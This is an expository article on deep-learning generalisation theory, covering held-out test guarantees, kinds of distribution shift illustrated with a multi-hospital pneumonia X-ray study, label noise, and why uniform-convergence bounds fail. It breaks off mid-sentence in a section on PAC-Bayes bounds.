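# Deep networks under distribution shift and noise: what theory guarantees and how models behave

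## Training data, test data and what a test score guarantees

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. To make a network that turns a chest X-ray into a diagnosis or a sentence into its translation, engineers collect examples with the right answers attached, called the training set, rather than writing the rule themselves. A computer then adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match those answers. Matching them does not guarantee that the function will be right on new inputs, and most of the mathematics on that question assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the training examples.

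The training distribution is the source of the training examples, described as a set of probabilities over inputs and answers. The test distribution is the source of the examples on which people later use or score the network. A distribution shift is any difference between the two. Under such a shift, the test inputs and the network's accuracy on them are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used chest X-rays from three American hospital systems that differed in nearly every way hospitals can. They trained networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai in New York, then tested them on X-rays from the third system, in Indiana.

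### Training step by step

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of a deep learning system: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. The architecture is the form of the function $f(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the set of all weights. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The dataset is a list of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input and its correct answer, or label.

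A loss is a number $\ell(f(x),y)$ that measures how bad the output $f(x)$ is when the right answer is $y$. The choice of loss determines how much each mistake matters. In an example from *Machine Learning* (Seldin, 2025), a fire alarm that misses a fire costs 3,000,000 kroner, while a needless call-out costs 2,000. The objective of training is to make the average loss over the training set small.

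The learning rule is usually some form of gradient descent. The weights start at random values, or at values left over from training on another task. The computer then works out the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the average loss $L$ fastest, and takes a step the opposite way:

$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta^{(t)}).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step. For example, a network with a single weight, $f(x)=wx$, and one training example, $x=2$ and $y=6$, has the squared loss $(2w-6)^2$. At $w=1$ the loss is 16 and the gradient is −16. With $\eta=0.05$ the first step moves $w$ to 1.8, where the loss is 5.76, and the second moves it to 2.28, where the loss is about 2.07. Further steps bring $w$ closer to 3, which fits the example exactly.

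Real training does the same with millions or billions of weights and estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples to save time. Zech and colleagues started from weights trained on everyday photographs and used a learning rate of 0.01. They divided the rate by ten after every pass through the data that did not improve results on a separate tuning set, and stopped training after three such passes.

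A classifier's training error is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong. This fraction changes in jumps as the weights change, so it has no useful gradient. Engineers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

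### Risk and the independence assumption

A low training error is easy to get and proves little. A lookup table that stores every training example has a training error of zero and can only guess at anything else. What users care about is the risk, or expected error, under the distribution $P$ from which examples come:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the probability of a mistake on a new example. Nobody can observe the risk directly, because that would require every example the source could produce. The generalisation gap is the risk under the training distribution minus the error on the training set.

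The gap tends to be positive because training selects the weights that do best on one particular sample, and part of their success may be luck with that sample. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by giving each candidate a single trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

Theorists assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) so that they can draw conclusions about the risk from a finite sample. Each example is drawn separately and carries no information about the others, and all training and test examples come from the same distribution. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that, under this assumption, every correlation present in training reappears at test time with the same strength. These include correlations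 nobody would want a network to use.

Either half of the assumption can fail. Mount Sinai's 42,396 X-rays came from only 12,904 patients, and two scans of one patient are not independent draws. Zech and colleagues therefore did not split any Mount Sinai or NIH patient's scans between the training and test data. Even then, several test scans of one patient carry less information than the same number of scans from different people.

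### What a held-out test set guarantees

The practical way to estimate the risk is to hold back some examples, train on the rest, and count the mistakes on the held-back examples. This estimate comes with a guarantee that has a short derivation.

Fix the trained network. For each of $n$ test examples write down 1 if the network is wrong and 0 if it is right. Under the independence assumption these are separate flips of a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability $R_P(f)$, and the test error $\hat R$ is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, a result of 1963 about averages of bounded independent quantities, limits how far such an average can stray:

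$$\Pr\big(|\hat R - R_P(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Set the right-hand side to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solve for the margin:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points. A network that gets 5% of those examples wrong therefore has a true error between about 3.6% and 6.4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many test examples. With 1,000 examples the margin is 4.3 percentage points, and with 100 it is 13.6.

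The formula is the same whatever the network's size, architecture or training method, because the test examples played no part in choosing the network. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls this the hold-out bound. A useful bound is much harder to derive from the training error, because it must allow for all the other functions that training could have picked. For deep networks, the older bounds of this kind are too loose to use.

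The margin is, if anything, wider than necessary, because it covers the worst case, a true error near 50%, where the measured error varies most. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calculates that a margin of one point needs about 10,000 examples by the usual normal approximation and about 15,000 by the one-sided Hoeffding inequality. For a network whose true error is 1%, two standard deviations on 10,000 examples are only 0.2 points.

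The 95% is a probability over random draws of the test set, so at most one test set in twenty would give an estimate that is off by more than the margin. The guarantee covers only the average error over the distribution, so a classifier with an error of 3% could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 3% of patients.

The guarantee also assumes that the network was chosen without seeing the test results. Suppose a team scores 1,000 networks on the same 10,000 examples. If it fixed all the networks beforehand, the margin that covers all of them at once grows only to 2.3 points, because it depends on the number of networks only through its logarithm. If each new network depends on the scores of earlier ones, that margin can be far too small. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives the possible bias after $k$ such networks on $n$ test examples as about $\sqrt{k/n}$,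 or around 30 points here.

Overfitting to the test set has mostly been milder in practice than in that worst case. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. One explanation is that networks resemble one another and make many of the same mistakes, so there are fewer independent chances for one of them to score well by luck. Another is that developers respond only when a model clearly beats the previous record.

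Allouah and Duchi doubt that the second explanation carries over to leaderboards that score a language model on many tasks, because there are many ways to be the best. They attacked four such benchmarks with thousands of submissions, using only feedback on which combinations of task scores no earlier submission had beaten. Averaged over the benchmarks, 95% of trials produced a winner that did not win on held-out data, compared with 49% when the only feedback was whether a submission set a new record in the overall score. These attacks were deliberate, and it is not known how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Still, a score on a fresh test is stronger evidence of how a model performs on new data than the same score on a test used for years in public competition.

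### Four kinds of distribution shift

The guarantees so far apply to the distribution that supplied the test examples. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men and took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the patients from the students almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. A large enough test set split off from the same samples would have confirmed this accuracy to within any chosen margin of error, but the classifier would have been useless in a clinic.

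Zech and colleagues evaluated their pneumonia networks by AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on scans from both NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on held-out scans from those two hospital systems and 0.815 on scans from Indiana.

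The network did about as well on Indiana's scans as on scans from each hospital system it was trained on. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's scans alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The pooled AUC was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's scans had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking the pooled scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network can apply such a rule, since a second network trained to recognise the hospital from the image was right on more than 99.9% of scans from either system. The Indiana AUC is uncertain, as it is based on only 39 pneumonia cases and has a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885.

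Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the general situation as

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f),$$

where $Q$ is the test distribution and $\Delta$ is the price of moving to it. A held-out test on data from $P$ pins down the first term and puts no limit on $\Delta$. Any limit has to come from an assumption about how $P$ and $Q$ are related, and the standard names for shifts describe such assumptions.

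| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, $P(x)$ | the rule from input to answer, $P(y\mid x)$ |
| Label shift | how common each answer is, $P(y)$ | what inputs with a given answer look like, $P(x\mid y)$ |
| Concept shift | the rule itself, $P(y\mid x)$ | nothing in particular |
| Support mismatch | $Q$ produces inputs that $P$ never does | nothing in particular |

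In covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the correct diagnosis for any given image stays the same. A new scanner or an older population can cause this kind of shift. For example, Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, and Indiana's were 50.

Label shift can make a classifier less useful without changing its error rate. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of pneumonia cases and clears 90% of healthy patients at every hospital, so its error rate is always 10%. At Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia, about 82% of its alarms would be correct. At Indiana's rate of 1.0%, only about 8% would be, so doctors there would soon start ignoring them.

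Concept shift means that the same input has a different right answer. The three hospital systems produced their labels in different ways. Curators in Indiana read the written reports, NIH used a rule-based language program, and Mount Sinai used a program trained on 405 hand-labelled reports. A borderline scan might well count as pneumonia in one system but not in another.

A distribution's support is the set of inputs it can produce. Support mismatch occurs when the test distribution can produce inputs that the training distribution cannot. For example, a training set that contains only adults holds no information about what pneumonia looks like in a small child, and adding more data from adults will not supply it.

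Moves between hospitals usually mix several kinds of shift, and the resulting drop in performance varies widely and can't be predicted from a classifier's test score at its home hospital. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies of CT and MRI classifiers and found a median fall in AUC of only about 0.03 at outside sites, though in one study the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports an average fall of 0.12. In *NeuroPlast*, the accuracy of a chest X-ray classifier trained on children in Guangzhou dropped from 97.9% to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Its AUC there was still 0.949, so it ranked the scans well, but its threshold for pneumonia was too low. By contrast, the brain-haemorrhage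 detector in *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation* had an AUC of 0.960 on scans from an emergency centre in Iraq that had supplied no training data.

### Label noise and input noise

Noise is a different problem from a change of hospital, although the two can overlap. Label noise means that some training or test examples have wrong labels. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020) describes it as a corruption process in which an example with input $x$ and true label $y$ receives the label $\tilde y$ with probability $p(\tilde y\mid y,x)$. Much of the theory simplifies this to $p(\tilde y\mid y)$, so that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. For example, if 30% of a group of scans show pneumonia, and the labelling program misses 20% of those cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other scans, the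 recorded pneumonia rate is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5%.

Label noise formally looks like concept shift, because the rule from input to label differs between the noisy data and the clean data. But under concept shift both sets of labels are correct by their own standards, whereas under label noise one set contains mistakes. In Mount Sinai's data it would be hard to separate the two.

Input noise is a random or accidental change to an input that leaves its right answer as it was, such as grain in a scan, a blurred photograph or a typing error in a question. Its size alone does not determine the harm, because a change of the same size can also be the work of an adversary. Random noise takes no account of the network. An adversarial change is the worst one available within some limit, so that the loss to worry about is

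$$\max_{\|\eta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f(x+\eta),y)$$

instead of an average over random $\eta$ (here the change to the input, no longer the learning rate).

Noise chosen by an opponent can move a model's score much further than random noise of the same size. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Zech and colleagues used, has 50,176 pixel values, and a simple model could add them up, each with a weight of +1 or −1. If every pixel shifts up or down at random by an amount $\varepsilon$, most of the shifts cancel and the score typically moves by about 224$\varepsilon$. If the direction of each shift is chosen to match its weight, the score moves by 50,176$\varepsilon$, which is 224 times as far, even though each pixel changes by the same amount. Deep networks are more complicated, but the example explains why good results under random noise do not imply safety against an opponent.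 The same distinction applies to labels, which can be wrong by accident or because someone chose which ones to falsify.

### Three complaints about deep learning

Critics make three complaints. The first is that theory cannot guarantee its own assumptions. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error due to chance in sampling, but no theorem can establish that next year's patients will resemble last year's, and classical theory does not even explain why deep networks do as well as they do on data from the same source. Simon and colleagues agree about classical theory but reply that a different kind is emerging, which predicts how training behaves on average instead of proving worst-case limits. The second complaint is that networks learn whatever correlations the training data contain, a hospital's mark as readily as the signs of a disease, which makes them unreliable on data very different from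 those they were trained on. The third is that networks are sensitive to noise, so wrong labels in training or small changes to an input in use can do disproportionate harm.

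## Why the older error bounds fail for deep networks

A held-out test measures a network's error but does not explain it. A bound is a proved upper limit on error that holds with a stated probability. Theorists have long wanted one that they could compute from the training set and that would show why a network does well on new data. Hoeffding's inequality cannot provide such a bound, because the network was fitted to the training examples.

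### Uniform convergence

The usual way round this is to prove something about every rule that training could have picked. Call the set of these rules the class $\mathcal H$. For a deep network, it contains one function for each setting of the weights. Uniform convergence means that, for most draws of the training set $S$, the training error and the true error are close for every rule in the class at once:

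$$\Pr\Big(\sup_{f\in\mathcal H}\big|R_P(f)-\hat R_S(f)\big|\le\varepsilon\Big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\hat R_S(f)$ is the error of $f$ on the training set, and the supremum is the worst case over all rules in the class. If the inequality holds, the trained network's true error is at most its training error plus $\varepsilon$, regardless of how training chose it.

For a class of $M$ rules, such as the 1,000 networks scored on one test set, the margin grows only to $\sqrt{\ln(2M/\delta)/(2n)}$. But weights vary continuously, so the class of rules a network can represent is infinite, and theorists need another way to measure its size.

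The classic measure is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of giving each point one of two labels, some rule in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension $d$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, straight lines in the plane can split three points that are not in a row in all eight possible ways. They cannot do this for any four points. If the points are the corners of a square, for instance, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The VC dimension of straight lines is therefore 3.

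*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives the resulting bound for $n$ training examples as

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal H}\big|R_P(f)-\hat R_S(f)\big|\le C\sqrt{\frac{d\ln(en/d)+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant, and estimates that a margin of five percentage points takes about 3,200 examples per unit of VC dimension. That makes about 9,600 examples for lines in the plane. A held-out test gives the same margin with about 740 examples at 95% confidence.

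Most modern networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. For a ReLU network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that the VC dimension lies between constant multiples of $WL\ln(W/L)$ and $WL\ln W$, so it usually exceeds the number of weights. Even if the VC dimension only equalled the number of weights, a network with 10,000 weights would need about 32 million examples, and one with 1.65 million weights would need more than 5 billion. With 50,000 examples, the larger network has $\sqrt{d/n}\approx 5.7$. The gap between two error rates can never exceed 1, so such a bound is vacuous, meaning that it is correct but excludes no possible outcome.

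A small VC dimension would not be a full explanation either, because it does not determine which rules are in the class. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that reversing every rule's answers on any fixed set of inputs leaves the VC dimension unchanged. A small VC dimension guarantees that training and true error are close, but both may be high.

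### Networks that fit random labels

The older bounds might have failed only because they count the whole class, while ordinary training reaches just a small part of it. Counting only that part would then give a useful bound. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how much of the class training can reach in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, with one drawn at random. They then trained standard networks on the relabeled data with the same settings they had used for the original labels.

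| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The image-recognition architectures Inception and AlexNet memorised essentially the whole training set even when the labels were random. This took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. Test accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing, because random labels have no relation to the images. The networks also fitted images of pure random noise.

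In another series of experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave each label a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every noise level, while the test error rose steadily towards 90% as more labels were randomised. At intermediate noise levels, the networks evidently learned the pattern in the correct labels and memorised the wrong ones.

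ImageNet is much larger, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 categories. A full-size Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels there, even though nobody had tuned its settings for the task. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, about the same as guessing, compared with 59.80% after training on the true labels.

A short construction shows why this is possible. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+k$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $k$ numbers each. The first layer places the inputs along a line so that no two coincide, and each of $n$ units switches on just before one of the points. Setting the units' output weights in order from left to right fits each point's label without changing the output at earlier points. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes about 102,000 weights, and the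 small Inception network had sixteen times as many.

### What the experiment rules out

Suppose a theorem bounds the generalisation gap using only the architecture, the number of weights, the training inputs and the training procedure. All of these were the same for true and random labels. Inception's gap on random labels was about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the gap was 14 points.

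Bounds based on VC dimension fail for this reason, and so do bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the rules in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the given inputs. For these networks, Rademacher complexity would be close to its maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues extend the objection to uniform stability, a limit on how much the loss on any input can change when one training example changes. Uniform stability is a worst case over all data sets, including randomly labelled ones, so it is the same for both runs.

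Explicit regularisation, meaning additions to training that are intended to prevent overfitting, was another candidate, but it helped only a little. Without random cropping of the images, Inception scored 86.03% on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and 85.75% without it. On ImageNet, the network still fitted 91.18% of random labels with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. AlexNet with weight decay, however, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

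The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels. A network that can memorise noise may still learn a simple rule when the data contain one. A learner's tendency to find some rules rather than others that fit the training data equally well is called its inductive bias. If gradient descent tends to find simple rules, the weights it finds on true labels should differ measurably from those it finds on random labels, and a bound could use that difference.

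### Bounds that depend on the trained weights

Theorists therefore looked for bounds that depend on a network's trained weights. Most of these bounds use three quantities. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. The margin on an example is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class. The distance from initialisation is how far the weights move during training.

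If a network gives the right answers by a wide margin and stretches its inputs little, small changes to its weights will not alter those answers. Many settings of the weights then act as the same rule, so the bound has fewer distinct rules to cover. The margin is not informative by itself, because multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times as wide without changing any answers. The bounds divide by the margin and multiply by the layers' spectral norms, which measure how much each layer can stretch its input, so this rescaling cancels out.

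Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky derived a leading bound of this type in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, write a close relative of it, without logarithmic factors, as

$$R_P(f)\le \hat R_{S,\gamma}(f)+O\!\left(\frac{BL\sqrt h}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W_k\|_2\;\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_k-Z_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|_2^2}}\right).$$

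The first term is the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$. In the second term, $B$ is the largest norm of an input, $h$ is the width of the layers, and $W_k$ and $Z_k$ are the final and initial weights of layer $k$. The product contains the spectral norms, and the square root at the end measures the distance from initialisation.

There was already reason to doubt that smaller weights mean lower test error. Zhang and colleagues had fitted a linear model to MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. When they preprocessed the images, the size of the fitted weights rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

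Nagarajan and Kolter then examined how the bounds change as the number of training examples, $n$, grows. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, with 1,024 units per layer and one example per gradient step, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$. The product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$, and the distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. The bounds therefore rose at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$, despite the $\sqrt n$ in their denominator. With ten times the data, the test error falls by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds rise by a factor of about 4.8 or more.

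The newer bounds can rise as data are added, which is a more serious fault than being too large. A bound that is a thousand times too high could still be useful for comparing networks if it rose and fell with the true error. The old bounds based on counting weights at least shrink as data are added. The newer bounds behaved better when networks were trained with larger batches, so the rise depends partly on how the network is trained.

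Choosing a larger $\gamma$ makes the second term smaller, but this did not rescue the bounds when Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, tried it on a small artificial task. The group set $\gamma$ to the median margin, which makes the first term one half, so the bound is already no better than guessing between two classes. The second term still grew with training-set size over most of the range.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on pictures of clothing and tracked its path norm, which combines the weights along every route through the network. With one common optimiser, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell as data were added, while with another, Adam, it fluctuated around 0.1. Cutting Adam's learning rate to a tenth raised the path norm above 100,000. The test error hardly changed, so the path norm does not measure what makes these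 networks accurate.

### A classifier that defeats uniform convergence

These failures might be specific to particular bounds, but Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a problem in which no two-sided uniform convergence bound can work.

Each input in their problem has a few signal coordinates and a very large number $D$ of noise coordinates. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is $x_1=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt n$, so it always reveals the label. The noise part $x_2$ consists of independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$ and has nothing to do with the label. A linear classifier computes the score $w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$ and answers with its sign. Starting from zero, one gradient step on the training set gives

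$$w_1=2nu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_{2,i}.$$

The signal weights point in the right direction. The noise weights are the sum of every training example's noise multiplied by that example's label, so the classifier has memorised the noise.

The table is for a case with 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates. It shows the score multiplied by the correct label, so a positive total means a correct answer.

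| Input | From the signal | From its own memorised noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | +4 | 0 | about 4 |
| Training example | +4 | +32 | about 36 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | +4 | −32 | about −28 |

Each total also varies by about 1 because of chance overlaps with the noise of other examples. The noise in a new example is almost perpendicular to everything the classifier has memorised, so the signal determines the answer, and the classifier misclassifies about 4 new examples in 100,000. But it misclassifies every example in $S'$, which is the training set $S$ with the sign of all its noise reversed.

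A uniform convergence bound cannot simply exclude $S'$, even though nobody would meet it in practice. Theorists may discard some unlucky data sets, with a total probability of up to $\delta$, but they must discard the same ones for all rules. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is exactly as likely a draw as $S$. If the discarded data sets have a total probability of at most a quarter, so do the data sets whose reversed partners were discarded. Both $S$ and $S'$ therefore remain for at least half of all draws. For nearly all of these draws, the classifier trained on $S$ has a tiny true error but an error of 100% on $S'$. The bound must cover this classifier on every remaining data set, including $S'$, so it must be close to 1.

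Narrowing the class does not help, because the theorem holds even for the smallest class that could be useful, which contains only the classifiers this algorithm produces from the remaining data sets. Setting the noise weights to zero would give a different classifier with few weights and an excellent bound, but the theorem shows that no uniform convergence argument of this kind can extend that bound to the original classifier.

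### Two hyperspheres

A linear classifier with a million useless inputs is a contrived case, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in an ordinary network. Their data had 1,000 dimensions and no separate noise coordinates. The two classes lay on concentric spheres, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on training sets of about 4,000 to 65,000 points, using batches of 64, until it classified 99% of the points correctly with a margin of at least 10.

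The test error fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. To build the bad data set, they moved every training point straight outwards or inwards onto the other sphere and switched its label to the correct one for its new position. Since both classes are spread evenly over their spheres, the new set is as likely to be drawn as the original training set. The network misclassified every point in the new set, even when the set held 60,000 points.

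Plots of the decision boundary suggest why. The boundary bulges around a training point far enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere, but it mostly stays between the spheres around random new points. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale and intricate close to the training data. The intricate parts would rarely affect new inputs, but they would make any bound that has to hold for all data sets at once too loose to be useful.

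### Limits of the result

In both examples the classifier does worse on a peculiar data set than on new data. Users worry about the opposite, a true error far above the training error, and a one-sided bound would limit only that gap. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to purely one-sided bounds, but they argue that existing techniques are in effect two-sided. They include in this PAC-Bayes bounds, which concern networks with randomly varied weights.

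Ebtekar and colleagues note that the theorem can have no one-sided version. Every classifier in the narrowed class has a tiny true error, so its true error cannot be far above its error on any data set. However, they also prove that one-sided uniform convergence can fail in a different linear problem. The learned rule predicts well in that problem, but among rules with weights no larger than its own, the largest amount by which true error exceeds training error grows without limit.

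Nagarajan and Kolter prove the failure only for the linear classifier and for an infinitely wide network with an unusual activation function. For the ReLU network, they rely on the experiment. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) therefore overstates their result when it says they proved that every uniform bound over a class fixed in advance is vacuous in deep learning.

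The result also does not contradict classical theory, in which a class of two-label classifiers is learnable exactly when uniform convergence holds. In that theory, "learnable" means that learning succeeds on every possible distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence may be necessary for learnability in this sense and still not explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

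### Bounds for a single trained network

One alternative is to analyse the training algorithm. Zhao explains that the generalisation gap must be small if changing one training example can never alter the network's loss by much, and that the proof concerns only the network that training produces. But Zhang and colleagues objected that the strongest form of this condition ignores the labels. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the proofs need a limit on how steeply the loss can change anywhere, and deep networks do not have one.

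Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, instead give each trained network its own measure of complexity. For fully connected networks they state their bound informally as

$$R_P(f)-\hat R_S(f)\lesssim\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^{L}(h_l+h_{l-1})\,r_{l-1}},$$

where $h_l$ is the width of layer $l$ and $r_{l-1}$ is the effective rank of the features that enter it, which is roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. This number can be far smaller than the width. In the widest network that Li and Xu trained on MNIST, the layers with 4,096 units had effective ranks between 12 and 59.

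Li and Xu's complexity measure also fell overall as the generalisation gap fell, when they compared ResNets of 20 to 110 layers on CIFAR-10. From the smallest network to the largest, the number of weights rose from 269,000 to 1.72 million, and the generalisation gap fell from 7.5 to 5.8 percentage points. Their measure rose at first but ended lower, falling from 8.8 million to 2.6 million, while the VC dimension rose from 67 million to 2.7 billion.

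The bound is still far from a usable guarantee. Dividing 2.6 million by 50,000 training images and taking the square root gives about 7, and any value above 1 is vacuous. To compute the bound from the training set alone, Li and Xu must also assume that the features vary in much the same directions on new data as on the training data, and they leave open when that is true. Giving each network its own bound does not by itself avoid Nagarajan and Kolter's argument, which they had already extended to two-sided bounds of that form.

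## Error bounds based on compressed model size

Uniform convergence gives every rule in a class the same margin, so the worst rules make the bound loose even if training never picks them. Another approach gives each rule its own margin. Theorists choose which rules to favour before they see the training data, and the bound is tight if training ends at one of the favoured rules. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that such bounds already explain much of what people find strange about deep networks.

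### One margin per rule

Start with a single rule $f$ that nobody chose by looking at the training set, and suppose that its loss always lies in a range of width $\Delta$. For error rates, $\Delta$ is 1. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality,

$$\Pr\big(R_P(f)\ge\hat R_S(f)+t\big)\le e^{-2nt^2/\Delta^2}.$$

Each rule $f$ has a prior weight $\pi(f)$, and the weights add up to at most 1. Each rule gets a share $\pi(f)\delta$ of the permitted failure probability $\delta$. Setting the right-hand side equal to this share and solving for $t$ gives that rule's margin.

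The chance that at least one rule exceeds its margin is no more than the sum of the shares, which is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule therefore stays within its margin, including whichever one training picks:

$$R_P(f)\le\hat R_S(f)+\Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(f)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

This is the countable-hypothesis bound, which applies to any set of rules that can be numbered. Deep networks qualify because a computer stores each parameter to a limited precision. Rules with a lower prior weight have wider margins, but the margin grows slowly as the prior weight falls. At 95% confidence and with 50,000 examples, the margin is 0.6 percentage points for a rule with a prior weight of one half and 1.3 percentage points for a rule with a prior weight of one in a million.

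The bound is valid even if the prior is wrong or training ignores it. The bound is loose, however, if the prior gives little weight to the rule that training finds.

### From file size to error bound

Wilson uses a prior that favours short descriptions. A rule that takes $C$ bits to store gets a weight of roughly $2^{-C}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. Marking where the file ends takes a few more bits, which gives

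$$\ln\frac{1}{\pi(f)}\le C\ln 2+2\ln C.$$

Ideally, $C$ would be the rule's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No general method can compute that length, but the size of any file that reproduces the network is an upper limit on it. The architecture and the code that loads the weights add nothing to this limit if they were fixed before training.

To compute the bound, one trains a network by any method, compresses it, and measures the compressed network's training error and file size. The table shows the second term of the bound for 50,000 examples at 95% confidence, with $\Delta=1$.

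| Stored model | Size in bits | Added to the training error |
|---|---|---|
| Ten million 32-bit weights, stored raw | 320,000,000 | about 47 |
| Compressed file of 10,000 bytes | 80,000 | about 0.75 |
| Compressed file of 1,000 bytes | 8,000 | about 0.24 |

The first bound is vacuous. With ten equally common classes, guessing gives an error of 90%, so the second bound improves on guessing only if the training error is below about 15%.

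Unlike the VC dimension, file size depends on whether the network fits true labels or random ones. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels in ten categories can reproduce them from the images, so for almost every draw of the labels, its file can't be much shorter than the roughly 166,000 bits needed to store them. A file of that size adds 1.07 to the training error, which makes the bound vacuous. True labels follow a pattern, so a much smaller file may be enough.

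### Bounds for a distribution over rules

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") cover a network that draws its weights at random from a distribution $Q$. Up to a small logarithmic term, they replace $\ln 1/\pi(f)$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

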